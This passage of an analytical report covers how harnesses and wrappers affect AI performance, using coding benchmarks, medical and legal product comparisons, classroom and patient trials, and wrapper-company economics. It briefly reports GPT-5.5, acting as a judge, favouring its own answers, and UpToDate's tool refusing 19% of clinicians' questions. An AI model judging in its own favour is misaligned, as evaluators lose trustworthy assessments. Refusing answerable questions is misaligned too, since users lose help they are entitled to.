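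The paper's main example comes from SWE-bench Pro, where the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. The top model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain from changing the harness is almost twice the 4.9-point gap between first and sixth place. A reader who sees only model names and scores can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or the harness.

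A standard harness may not be enough to compare models. The HAL team expected models and harnesses to be loosely coupled, so that one harness per benchmark would rank models fairly, but Opus 4.5 scored about half as much in CORE-Agent as in Claude Code. After that result, the team called on companies to disclose their harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues suggest testing a model in a product's harness to predict how it will do in that product, and taking its best score across several harnesses to estimate the most it can do.

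Another objection is that the harness rarely changes which model comes out ahead, so disclosure would add little. In response, the paper cites the six reversals in its own experiment, but three of them depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one extra solved task in 200 attempts. Models that close together would often change places if someone reran the test.

The paper accepts that separating the model from the harness is artificial for people choosing a product, since customers use the two together, but not for leaderboards that people read as rankings of models. Leaderboards need to name the harness for both uses, because a buyer who sees Opus 4.5's 78% on CORE-Bench may get 42% in another harness.

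A more practical difficulty is that companies compete on their harnesses, so they have good reason to keep the details private. Disclosure also wouldn't stop a company from trying many harnesses and publishing only the best result, as the paper acknowledges. A card would identify the harness behind that result without showing how many others the company had tried.

Naming the harness and its version is a much smaller request, and some leaderboards already do it. One coding leaderboard from Snorkel AI lists the model, harness, reasoning setting and software version for each run. It includes GPT-6 Astra at two reasoning settings, but the runs also used different versions of Codex, 0.153.3 and 0.159.2. Because the versions are listed, readers can see that the difference between the runs may not be due to the reasoning setting alone.

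## Medical and legal products tested against general-purpose models

Companies that sell AI assistants to doctors and lawyers rarely publish the version of their harness, and many don't name the model inside it. Outsiders therefore can't hold the model fixed and change the software, as the controlled experiments did. They can give the product and a general-purpose model the same questions and have someone grade the answers. This is a sensible test for a buyer choosing between the two, but it doesn't separate the effects of the model, the retrieval and the instructions. In medicine, two such studies appeared within a few weeks of each other in 2026 and reached opposite results.

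### OpenEvidence loses one comparison and wins another

Both studies tested OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature and cites its sources. Verified clinicians in the United States can use it for free, with advertisements. The company estimates that 40% of physicians use it, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak's news article on the dispute that followed.

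In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant sold with a medical reference work, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, general-purpose models that could all search the web.

The researchers used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, from the public MedQA set, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with marking criteria for each. They also used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians graded the answers to the clinicians' questions without knowing which system wrote each answer. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and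 clarity.

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the scores on the two public tests. The physicians' grades come from the *Peer Review File* (2026), the journal's record of the researchers' exchange with their reviewers.

| System | Exam questions | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
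| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models scored higher on every test, but by very different margins. On the exam, Claude answered three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a difference that could easily be chance. On HealthBench the gaps were 14 to 27 points. On the clinicians' own questions they were about 0.3 to 0.45 on a scale where 3 means acceptable, and every system averaged above 3. The physicians found no significant difference in how often the systems gave harmful advice or made things up. The clinical tools also did no better than Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results.

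The journal's reviewers objected to HealthBench in particular because OpenAI created it, an OpenAI model scored highest on it, and the three general-purpose models being tested also graded the answers. Vishwanath's group accepted much of this criticism and named the physicians' grades as their main evidence. The questions behind those grades were never public, so no model could have trained on them.

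The public tests also put the clinical tools at a disadvantage. The first version of Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues' *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025) used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the revision, the researchers ran newer general models in February 2026, but the clinical tools' exam and HealthBench answers dated from September to November 2025. They queried every system at the same time only on the clinicians' questions.

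*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which again had web search. It used questions that American physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, slightly reworded by an AI model to remove identifying details. Each of 149 physicians received questions from their own specialty and saw two unlabelled answers side by side in the same format. They chose the better answer, or called the two about equal, on accuracy, usefulness in care, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Across 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions, OpenEvidence came first on all five.

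### What a win difference measures

Feng and colleagues report their results as win differences. For any two systems,

win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

Ties count towards the number of comparisons but are neither wins nor losses. The win difference runs from −100%, for a system that always loses, to +100%, for one that always wins. Feng and colleagues score each system by averaging its win differences against the other three.

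Suppose a medical tool faces three rivals ten times each.

| Rival | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | +40% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | +20% |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | +10% |

The tool's overall win difference is the average, +23%. Replacing A with a stronger rival that beats the tool as often as it loses to it would lower the average to +10%, even though the tool's answers haven't changed. A win difference therefore depends on which rivals are in the test.

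On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. The scores sum to zero because each win for one system is a loss for another. In comparisons with GPT-5.5 alone, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of cases, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the rest.

The 24.7% figure measures which answers physicians preferred, not how many were right or wrong. A physician can prefer the more precise of two correct answers. Much of OpenEvidence's lead also comes from mild preferences. When Feng and colleagues counted only ratings of "much better" as wins, its figure for accuracy fell to +9.6%.

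OpenEvidence's largest lead was on quality of sources, at +38.8%, even though physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations. Answers sometimes name a guideline in the text, but the physicians may also have been influenced by their general impression of the answer. The lead on sources was larger, at +59.3%, in a separate group that saw the citations. That makes sense for a product designed around citing the literature, but the citation style may also have revealed which answer was OpenEvidence's.

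The table shows the win differences for accuracy under other conditions.

| Comparisons counted | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, text only | +24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| Citations shown as well | +35.7 | −11.2 | −9.3 | −15.3 |
| The system's answer was the longer one | +35.9 | +7.1 | +6.1 | +2.1 |
| The system's answer was the shorter one | +17.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 | −23.2 |
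| Physician has an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 | −5.8 | −4.4 | −21.4 |
| Physician has no account | +22.6 | −3.6 | −4.6 | −16.2 |
| HealthBench questions | +14.1 | −9.1 | −2.9 | −8.0 |

Physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Its poor result is therefore partly due to its short answers, and an instruction to write more might have improved it. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because its answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and it still came out ahead when its answer was shorter.

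### Why the two studies disagree

Vishwanath's group tested the systems on questions that clinicians had asked a hospital's GPT, while Feng's group used questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher whom Spichak interviewed, looks up simple things such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each study used the kind of question that the tool it drew from already handled well. Feng's sample includes plenty of look-ups, such as the size at which a lung nodule counts as a mass. Feng and colleagues say that OpenEvidence's success is not very surprising, since the company tuned it for these users.

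The difference in questions probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies also reached different results on HealthBench. In Vishwanath's study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model on that benchmark. In Feng's study, physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and again preferred OpenEvidence, though by a smaller margin than on questions from its own users.

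AI models graded the HealthBench answers in Vishwanath's study and physicians judged the answers in Feng's, but this difference doesn't seem to explain the reversal either. Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the pairs of answers to OpenEvidence users' questions that the physicians had judged. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and all three ranked the general models differently from the physicians, but they mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best.

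Newer general models can't explain the different results, because they should have made the June test harder for OpenEvidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. Graders rated it well above OpenEvidence in February, but OpenEvidence came out ahead in June. OpenEvidence may have improved, but the company gives no version numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much the product changed between autumn 2025, when Vishwanath's group collected its HealthBench answers, and June 2026.

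The grading methods also differed. On HealthBench, a grader checks one answer against criteria written in advance, which rewards covering every criterion. A physician who compares two answers can give credit for strengths that such criteria leave out. Vishwanath's graders also scored each answer to the clinicians' questions on its own, using a general scale, and they didn't necessarily specialise in the field the question came from.

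Finally, the two groups got OpenEvidence's answers in different ways. Vishwanath's group typed questions into the website because the company offered no public programming interface. Feng's group had access to one and used it partly because text copied from the website can be cut off or badly formatted. This difference may matter because OpenEvidence's weakness in the *Nature Medicine* study was presentation. It scored lowest there on clarity, at 2.84, and 13 of the 18 comments that complained of disorganised writing in low-scoring answers were about OpenEvidence. Feng's display gave all answers the same formatting, which may have hidden some of this problem, though a doctor using the website would still see it.

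Graders agreed only modestly with one another in both studies, so the averages are more reliable than any single rating. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so someone could regrade the same answers one at a time on Vishwanath's scale and see how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the grading. The reverse test is harder because Vishwanath's group released only a sample of the clinicians' questions.

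#### Who ran the studies

OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection for the study it won, supplied the questions, emailed 12,000 physicians, ran the survey and paid the respondents. Only 1.8% responded, and 78 of the 149 who finished had OpenEvidence accounts. However, none of the authors works for the company, the analyst didn't know which system was which, and physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence. The low response rate is probably a bigger concern than deliberate bias, since doctors who reply to an email from OpenEvidence may like its style of answer whether or not they have an account.

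OpenEvidence has also accused Eric Oermann and his co-authors on the *Nature Medicine* study of a conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company says that they asked for access to its system to help build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. OpenEvidence has asked the journal to retract the study. Oermann says that they stand by the study and disclosed their interests as the journal requires.

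Taken at face value, the *Nature Medicine* study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that in February 2026, clinicians at one hospital would on average have got slightly better answers from a general model with web search than from either clinical tool. Feng's study supports the conclusion that by June, specialists preferred OpenEvidence's answers to the questions that doctors bring to it. Both conclusions could be true. Neither study followed what doctors did with the answers or what happened to their patients.

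### The model inside the product

Neither result shows what OpenEvidence's retrieval adds to its base model. TechTarget notes that the base models of the clinical tools are not public, so outsiders cannot run the same model without the retrieval.

Suppose a product uses a model that would score 60 alone, and its retrieval raises the score to 75. A newer general model with its own web search scores 80, so the product loses by 5 points although its retrieval added 15. If the company then switches to a better model and the product scores 85, it wins, even if its retrieval now adds less than before. A product comparison measures the whole system as sold on the day of the test. It can help a doctor choose a system, but it doesn't show how much the specialist software contributes.

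The general models in both studies could search the web, so the tests are closer to comparing retrieval from a selected medical literature with retrieval from the open web than to comparing a specialised system with a bare model. The models that processed the results also differed and were partly unknown.

#### Doctorina

Doctorina, an assistant that patients consult directly, is unusual because its makers have disclosed which models it uses. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) conducts the consultation, GPT-5 (August 2025) writes the final recommendation, and smaller models translate and handle follow-up. The harness passes work between them and keeps track of the consultation.

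*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya et al., 2026) tested the product on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Each case opened with a short complaint. Another copy of o3 played the patient and revealed further facts only when asked, so a system had to choose good questions as well as interpret the answers. Eight physicians each handled 30 cases in a session of about six hours, without reference books. Other physicians graded the final diagnoses and plans.

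| System | Correct main diagnosis | Proposed tests (0 to 100) | Proposed treatment (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

In this study, a harness around 2025 models did about as well as the best general-purpose models of 2026, and considerably better than some of them. If the result is right, the harness may be adding a lot. But the study doesn't include runs of o3 or GPT-5 alone on the same cases, which would be the obvious way to find out. Nkansah and colleagues say their comparison doesn't separate the harness's contribution from that of the models, and they suggest experiments that would.

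The general models also had little guidance. Each received the instruction "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient", while Doctorina had detailed instructions for every stage. A thin wrapper with a page of good advice on taking a medical history might have closed some of the gap. In the medical calculator tests, adding a worked example to the prompt doubled a small model's score.

Doctorina's lead over the strongest rivals is also uncertain. Its 3-point advantage over Kimi K3 in diagnosis could be due to chance. The table shows the more complete of two eligible runs, and in the other run Doctorina's treatment plans scored 8 points below Claude Opus 5's. The graders could see which system produced each answer, and different groups of graders marked Doctorina and the general models, so some of the score differences may come from the graders.

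Six of the nine authors have ties to Doctorina, including its co-founder and chief medical officer, its clinical lead and three people who worked on the technology. These ties are a good reason to want graders who don't know whose answers they are marking, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

#### OpenEvidence's own models

OpenEvidence is becoming less like a typical wrapper. Its January 2026 funding announcement described a set of proprietary medical models, with a central one that passes each question to the most suitable specialist model. In September it announced four models, which TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* describes. Osler, the new default, answers in under five seconds, while Sackett searches for longer and takes about 30 seconds. Snow spends up to five minutes on a report, and Darwin is a research model for selected partners.

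Darwin answered all 660 questions on a MedQA exam correctly. Claude Fable 5 missed two (99.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol missed six (99.1%). These scores are too close for the test to rank the leading systems any longer. As recently as the autumn of 2025, OpenEvidence's product was getting one question in ten wrong.

The company also reports leads on harder tests. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* lists 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM. AMBOSS, which sells a rival clinical tool, describes NOHARM as a safety benchmark with 100 real cases that physicians at Stanford Health Care had referred to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible decisions by how appropriate or harmful they would be. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers mentioned that a specialised model had already very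 narrowly beaten the best general one on this benchmark.

These are OpenEvidence's own results for a model that most doctors can't use, so they are weak evidence about the answers Osler gives in five seconds. A company can also call a model "proprietary" whether it trained the model from scratch or adapted someone else's. If OpenEvidence does now train its own, comparing its product with Claude or GPT tests one company's model and software against another's. That comparison may be more useful to hospitals than the old argument about wrappers, but it can't show what specialist software adds to a general model.

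### Legal research

Retrieval can help with legal research because a lawyer needs the exact case or statute, and a model that recalls it imperfectly may invent a citation. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant suppliers. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support the answer, for between 17% and 33% of questions. They did better than GPT-4 without retrieval but fell far short of what some of the marketing had promised. Both the tools and the models have changed a great deal since.

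In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, compared four legal products with lawyers on seven tasks. It included no general-purpose product, and adding one was the most common request it received afterwards. In October, its *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT with three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Six large law firms helped write about 200 questions on US law, with model answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing where they came from. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and suitability for sending to a colleague or client 10%.

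All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The small gap between the products matters more here than their lead over the lawyers. ChatGPT was accurate 80% of the time, the same as the average of the three legal products. It was more accurate than the average legal product on five of the ten question types and equal on one.

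The legal products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for their sources on average. Sources carry a weight of 40%, so this adds about 2.4 points to the overall score and accounts for most of the legal products' small lead. The gain may matter more to a lawyer than its size suggests, because courts have repeatedly caught lawyers submitting citations that an AI had invented. ChatGPT did better on sources only when the question needed very recent information, since it searches the open web and the legal products often search only their own databases.

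The test didn't fully measure how well the products find sources. Some of them let a user choose which courts to search, so Vals AI wrote that choice into each question, for example by telling every system to search federal case law. This narrowed the search for ChatGPT as well. Vals AI also left out the products' specialised workflows, which might have helped with the one question that asked for a survey of the law in all 50 states.

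The products in the study may not represent the market. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI tests a product only with its maker's consent and lets the maker withdraw before publication, so a company that expects a poor result can opt out. At least one company in the study is also a Vals AI customer. The answers date from July 2025, and neither ChatGPT nor the legal products would use the same models today.

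### When retrieval makes answers worse

A retrieval-based system usually instructs the model to base its answer on the documents the system finds. If the right document isn't in the database, the system can refuse or answer from whatever it did find. The best match may be a case from another state or one that a higher court has overruled, and the Stanford group found such errors. A model without those instructions might have answered correctly from memory.

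In Vals AI's test, Midpage and ChatGPT each failed to find suitable documents for eight questions, and Alexi for two. ChatGPT's answers usually disclosed this and drew on its training data instead, which often earned partial credit. The legal products answered less often in this situation. On the 50-state question, Alexi didn't search for each state's law and gave only an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT gave a correct and complete answer but cited poor sources. A lawyer would have to check either answer, but ChatGPT's would be a more useful starting point.

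UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the clinicians' questions in the *Nature Medicine* study, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused between 1% and 3%. These refusals could account for much of its low score. If its average of 3.17 includes the refusals, and graders scored each one between 1 and 2, the answers it did give averaged about 3.4 to 3.7, roughly level with the general models. Wang and colleagues also found that their medical harnesses differed much more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were.

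A doctor may prefer a tool that refuses to answer over one that guesses, especially about a drug dose, and can then look elsewhere. Whether a 19% refusal rate is too high depends on how often a general model would have been wrong on the same questions. The *Nature Medicine* study's data could show this, because all the systems received the same 100 questions, but the published averages don't separate out the ones that UpToDate refused. If the general models did well on those, UpToDate's caution deprived its users of useful answers, but if they did badly, the scoring penalised UpToDate for a useful feature.

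## Trials in which people used a specialised or a general assistant

A good answer helps a doctor or a law student only if they use it well. People may copy an assistant's mistakes, reject its correct advice, or rely on it so much that they never learn to do the work. To measure these effects, researchers randomly assign people different assistants and grade the people's work rather than the assistant's answers.

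The assistant with the higher score can give the worse result. Suppose an assistant is right with probability *s*, and its user keeps every right answer and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones. The finished work is then right with probability

s + (1 − s)c

If an assistant is right 90% of the time but gives no sources, and its user catches and fixes one mistake in ten, the finished work is right 91% of the time. If an assistant is right only 85% of the time but cites sources that help the user catch and fix six mistakes in ten, the finished work is right 94% of the time. This calculation leaves out what people learn while they work, which in a school matters more than the finished work.

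### A maths tutor that withholds the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems.

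The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the resources students had during practice. The control group had its notes and textbook. The GPT Base group also had a plain chat interface to GPT-4, and the GPT Tutor group had the same interface and model with a longer prompt.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes both prompts. The GPT Base prompt states the problem and tells GPT-4 to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. The GPT Tutor prompt adds the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to them. It tells GPT-4 to ask for the student's work, give small hints and never reveal the full solution. For example, when a student is asked to find a line parallel to another, GPT-4 should start by asking what the student knows about the slopes of parallel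 lines.

| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

These scores are the control group's averages plus the estimated effect of each tool. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no detectable difference to exam scores, so its students seem to have learned no more than the control group.

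The longer prompt changed two things, which probably had different effects. Including the correct solution mattered most during practice. When the researchers asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. On problems that GPT-4 always solved, the estimated gain in practice was 36 points for GPT Base and 34 for GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's large lead in practice therefore came mainly from problems that GPT-4 often got wrong. A current model would get few of them wrong, so the lead would probably disappear.

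The instruction to withhold the answer is the more likely reason that GPT Tutor's students did better in the exam. GPT Base's students most often asked for the answer, and they seem to have copied what they got. They knew enough arithmetic to catch GPT-4's slips, but these lowered their practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. Their *c* in the formula above was close to zero. GPT-4's wrong methods had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, so the students probably lost marks because they had skipped the practice, not because the model had taught them something false. A model that was always right would not solve this problem and might make copying more tempting.

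A benchmark that asked both assistants for the answer would score GPT Base at 51% and GPT Tutor close to zero, because GPT Tutor's prompt forbids it to give the answer. Students also misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

### Choosing the next problem

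A tutor can also choose what a student practises next. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026), tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, prompted not to give answers until a student had made a serious effort. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem for the other half.

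The algorithm estimates a student's starting level on a topic, the level the student could reach, and how fast the student learns. A language model reads the student's attempts and chatbot conversations, counts the serious attempts and judges the quality of the questions. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of problems and sets the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted result. It repeats this after every problem.

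On a written exam taken without devices, students with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those without it, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. The uncertainty range is wide, about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python had no detectable gain. Students with and without the algorithm completed about the same number of problems, but those with it spent longer on them and asked the chatbot better questions.

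Both groups in the trial used the same chatbot, so the gain came from the software around it. The NanoHarness experiment also isolated one part of a specialised system, but without users. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who joined. Most of the others dropped out or were excluded by the researchers, though dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups. All the students had volunteered, according to the Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, and the algorithm might do less for students taking a course they did not choose.

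### Law students with two kinds of assistant

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared Vincent AI, a specialised legal tool, with o1-preview, a general model and one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. The legal information company vLex built Vincent AI on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a weaker model than o1-preview. The tool retrieves legal sources and supplies ready-made prompts for common tasks.

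In autumn 2024, 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan completed six tasks that a junior lawyer might get. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, according to Needham (2025) in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*. Each student did two tasks with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI. Law professors graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The results below come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), except for the number of fabrications in work done without AI, which vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes from the study.

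| Result compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher quality, in four of six tasks | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% | |
| Less time, in five of six tasks | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% | |
| More quality per minute | 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% | |
| Invented cases or facts (total) | 3 | 11 | 4 |

Both tools made the writing clearer and better organised. Only o1-preview deepened the legal analysis, and it did so in three of the six tasks. o1-preview improved accuracy only when students analysed a single document they had been given, which makes sense because that task depends less on outside sources. Neither tool improved the quality of the one contract the students drafted.

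The gains in quality per minute look too large to fit the reported gains in quality and savings of time. o1-preview's largest gain in quality and largest saving of time would together give a gain of 78%, not 140%, even if both came in the same task. The researchers may have calculated the ratio for each student before averaging, in which case a few very fast students could raise the average a lot. The students also reported their own times. The journal version gives a range of 50% to 130% for the significant gains.

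The difference in hallucinations could matter a great deal to a lawyer, but the counts are small, and each comes from about 250 pieces of work. If both tools were equally prone to hallucinate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time, and more often if several hallucinations came from the same student. vLex's announcement said that its tool hallucinated less than human researchers did, but that claim is based on 3 hallucinations against 4. The counts include only hallucinations left in the finished work, so they also depend on how often students caught them.

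In the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry et al., 2024), the researchers state that they wanted to know what the software around a model adds. No group used GPT-4o alone, so this comparison, like the tests of medical products, can't separate the software's effect from the model's. The researchers registered the trial in December, after the students had finished, which gives less protection against choosing favourable measures than registering beforehand.

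### Patients preparing to see a doctor

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a trial by Google researchers, avoids the problem of mixed models. People with an upcoming medical appointment used one of three chatbots in the Google Health app. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same interface, and only the prompts differed. The control prompt told the model to answer health questions, avoid diagnosis and keep a summary for the visit. The other two prompts told it to ask about the patient's situation, explain what to expect, give general health information and suggest questions for the doctor, in sequence. One of them also asked for shorter answers. These two versions did about equally well, so the researchers combined their results.

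After the conversation, 73.8% of patients who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the control. Confidence about what to ask rose from 67.1% to 81.4%. Three doctors who did not know the study's design reviewed 272 completed conversations. They rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the control conversations, and found no significant difference in safety.

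The model could evidently do these things already, but it did them more often when prompted to, and most patients wouldn't think to write such a prompt. The thin wrapper supplied the instructions for them. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily make the wrapper useless, unless it learned to offer the same guidance unprompted.

The patients' own ratings are harder to interpret because they had no significant correlation with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations, and the students in Bastani's trial also misjudged how much their tools had helped. The doctors found the suggested questions comprehensive about equally often in both groups (89.0% and 88.5%), but thought the structured chatbot's questions suited the patient better. It is unknown whether the preparation changed the appointment, because only 59 people reported a visit within two weeks, 13 of them from the control group. About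 70% in each group said they had raised the topics they had prepared.

The groups were also less comparable than random assignment would normally make them. Tan and colleagues removed conversations that were empty, had nothing to do with health or began outside the intended part of the app. They kept 46% of the structured conversations and 37% of the control ones, and more of the remaining patients with the structured chatbot were preparing to see a specialist. When the researchers adjusted for the type of visit and other differences, the gains in feeling prepared and knowing what to ask remained.

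### Newer models and longer use

Companies have since replaced all the models in these trials with much stronger ones. Results that came from the models' mistakes, such as GPT Tutor's lead in practice and perhaps o1-preview's fabrications, are the most likely to have changed. A better model may not change the students' copying or the patients' unreliable sense of how well the chatbot had served them, because these are human habits. The law students' trial is also out of date in testing retrieval and a reasoning model separately. LawNext reports that vendors were already combining the two in 2025, and Schwarcz and colleagues expected the combination to do better than either alone.

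Most of the trials were short. A law student who uses a tool for two tasks has little chance to learn which of its answers need checking, and daily use may make a lawyer either more careful or more complacent. Even over the four sessions of the Turkish trial, students using GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or tried the problem themselves instead of asking for the answer.

Measuring the effect of each part of a product separately would take many more people. Researchers could measure what Vincent AI's legal software adds by testing GPT-4o and o1-preview, each with and without it. Finding out whether the software helps one model more than the other takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Even with 770 students, the Taipei trial found an effect of a single part that was only just statistically significant.

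## What the sales and survival of wrapper companies show

Investors and founders often treat a wrapper's business results as evidence of how much it adds to the model. Sceptics point to the many products that lost their customers when a better model came out. Enthusiasts point to Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies and that SpaceX bought for $60 billion in 2026.

### The argument over thin wrappers

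A company that sells a thin wrapper buys the most important part of its product, the model, from a possible competitor. The model's maker can copy the wrapper's best feature into its own chat product. It knows before anyone else what its next model can do, and it can see from its customers' traffic which uses are growing. The wrapper company also pays for every query, so its costs rise with use, whereas ordinary software costs little to supply to one more customer. If the wrapper stores nothing the customer needs, the customer can switch to a rival in minutes.

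The Chinese journalist Zhu Yingli (祝颖丽, 2026), in *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* ("Users and revenue, but AI apps are not a good business"), interviewed founders this had happened to. One sold a tool for writing academic essays. In 2023 an essay cost 0.1 to 0.2 yuan to generate and sold for about 70 yuan, and the company took in about 10 million yuan. By 2025 the chatbots Kimi and DeepSeek were writing long texts cheaply or for free, and the tool's revenue fell from tens of thousands of yuan a day to nothing.

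Devv Search, a search engine for programmers that cited its sources, came out in November 2023 and earned several hundred thousand dollars in six months. Its founder had expected the search business to last a year or two before the company moved on to code generation, but it lasted half a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made it practical for a model to write and run code itself, and programmers got this ability partly through Cursor, another company's wrapper, which therefore helped to overtake Devv.

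A third founder raised over a million dollars in December 2025 for a product that turned a written request into a sequence of automated steps. Skills became popular a month later, and investors decided that skills would replace such products. The company still had customers, but it could not raise its next round.

Defenders of wrappers reply that customers pay for more than answers. A product may fit the way a team already works, store its records, and control who can see or change what. Xiao Hong, the founder of the agent company Manus, said in 2025 that "a shell has a shell's value". Some companies began to offer more of this after the chatbots caught up with them. The writing tool Copy.ai, for example, now connects to its customers' sales processes and customer databases.

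Choice among models is also valuable, because the best model changes often and, as the controlled experiments found, depends on the task. According to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026), developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used. A wrapper can offer this choice only while its suppliers agree. Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would give it no future ones. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of owner. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers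 who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

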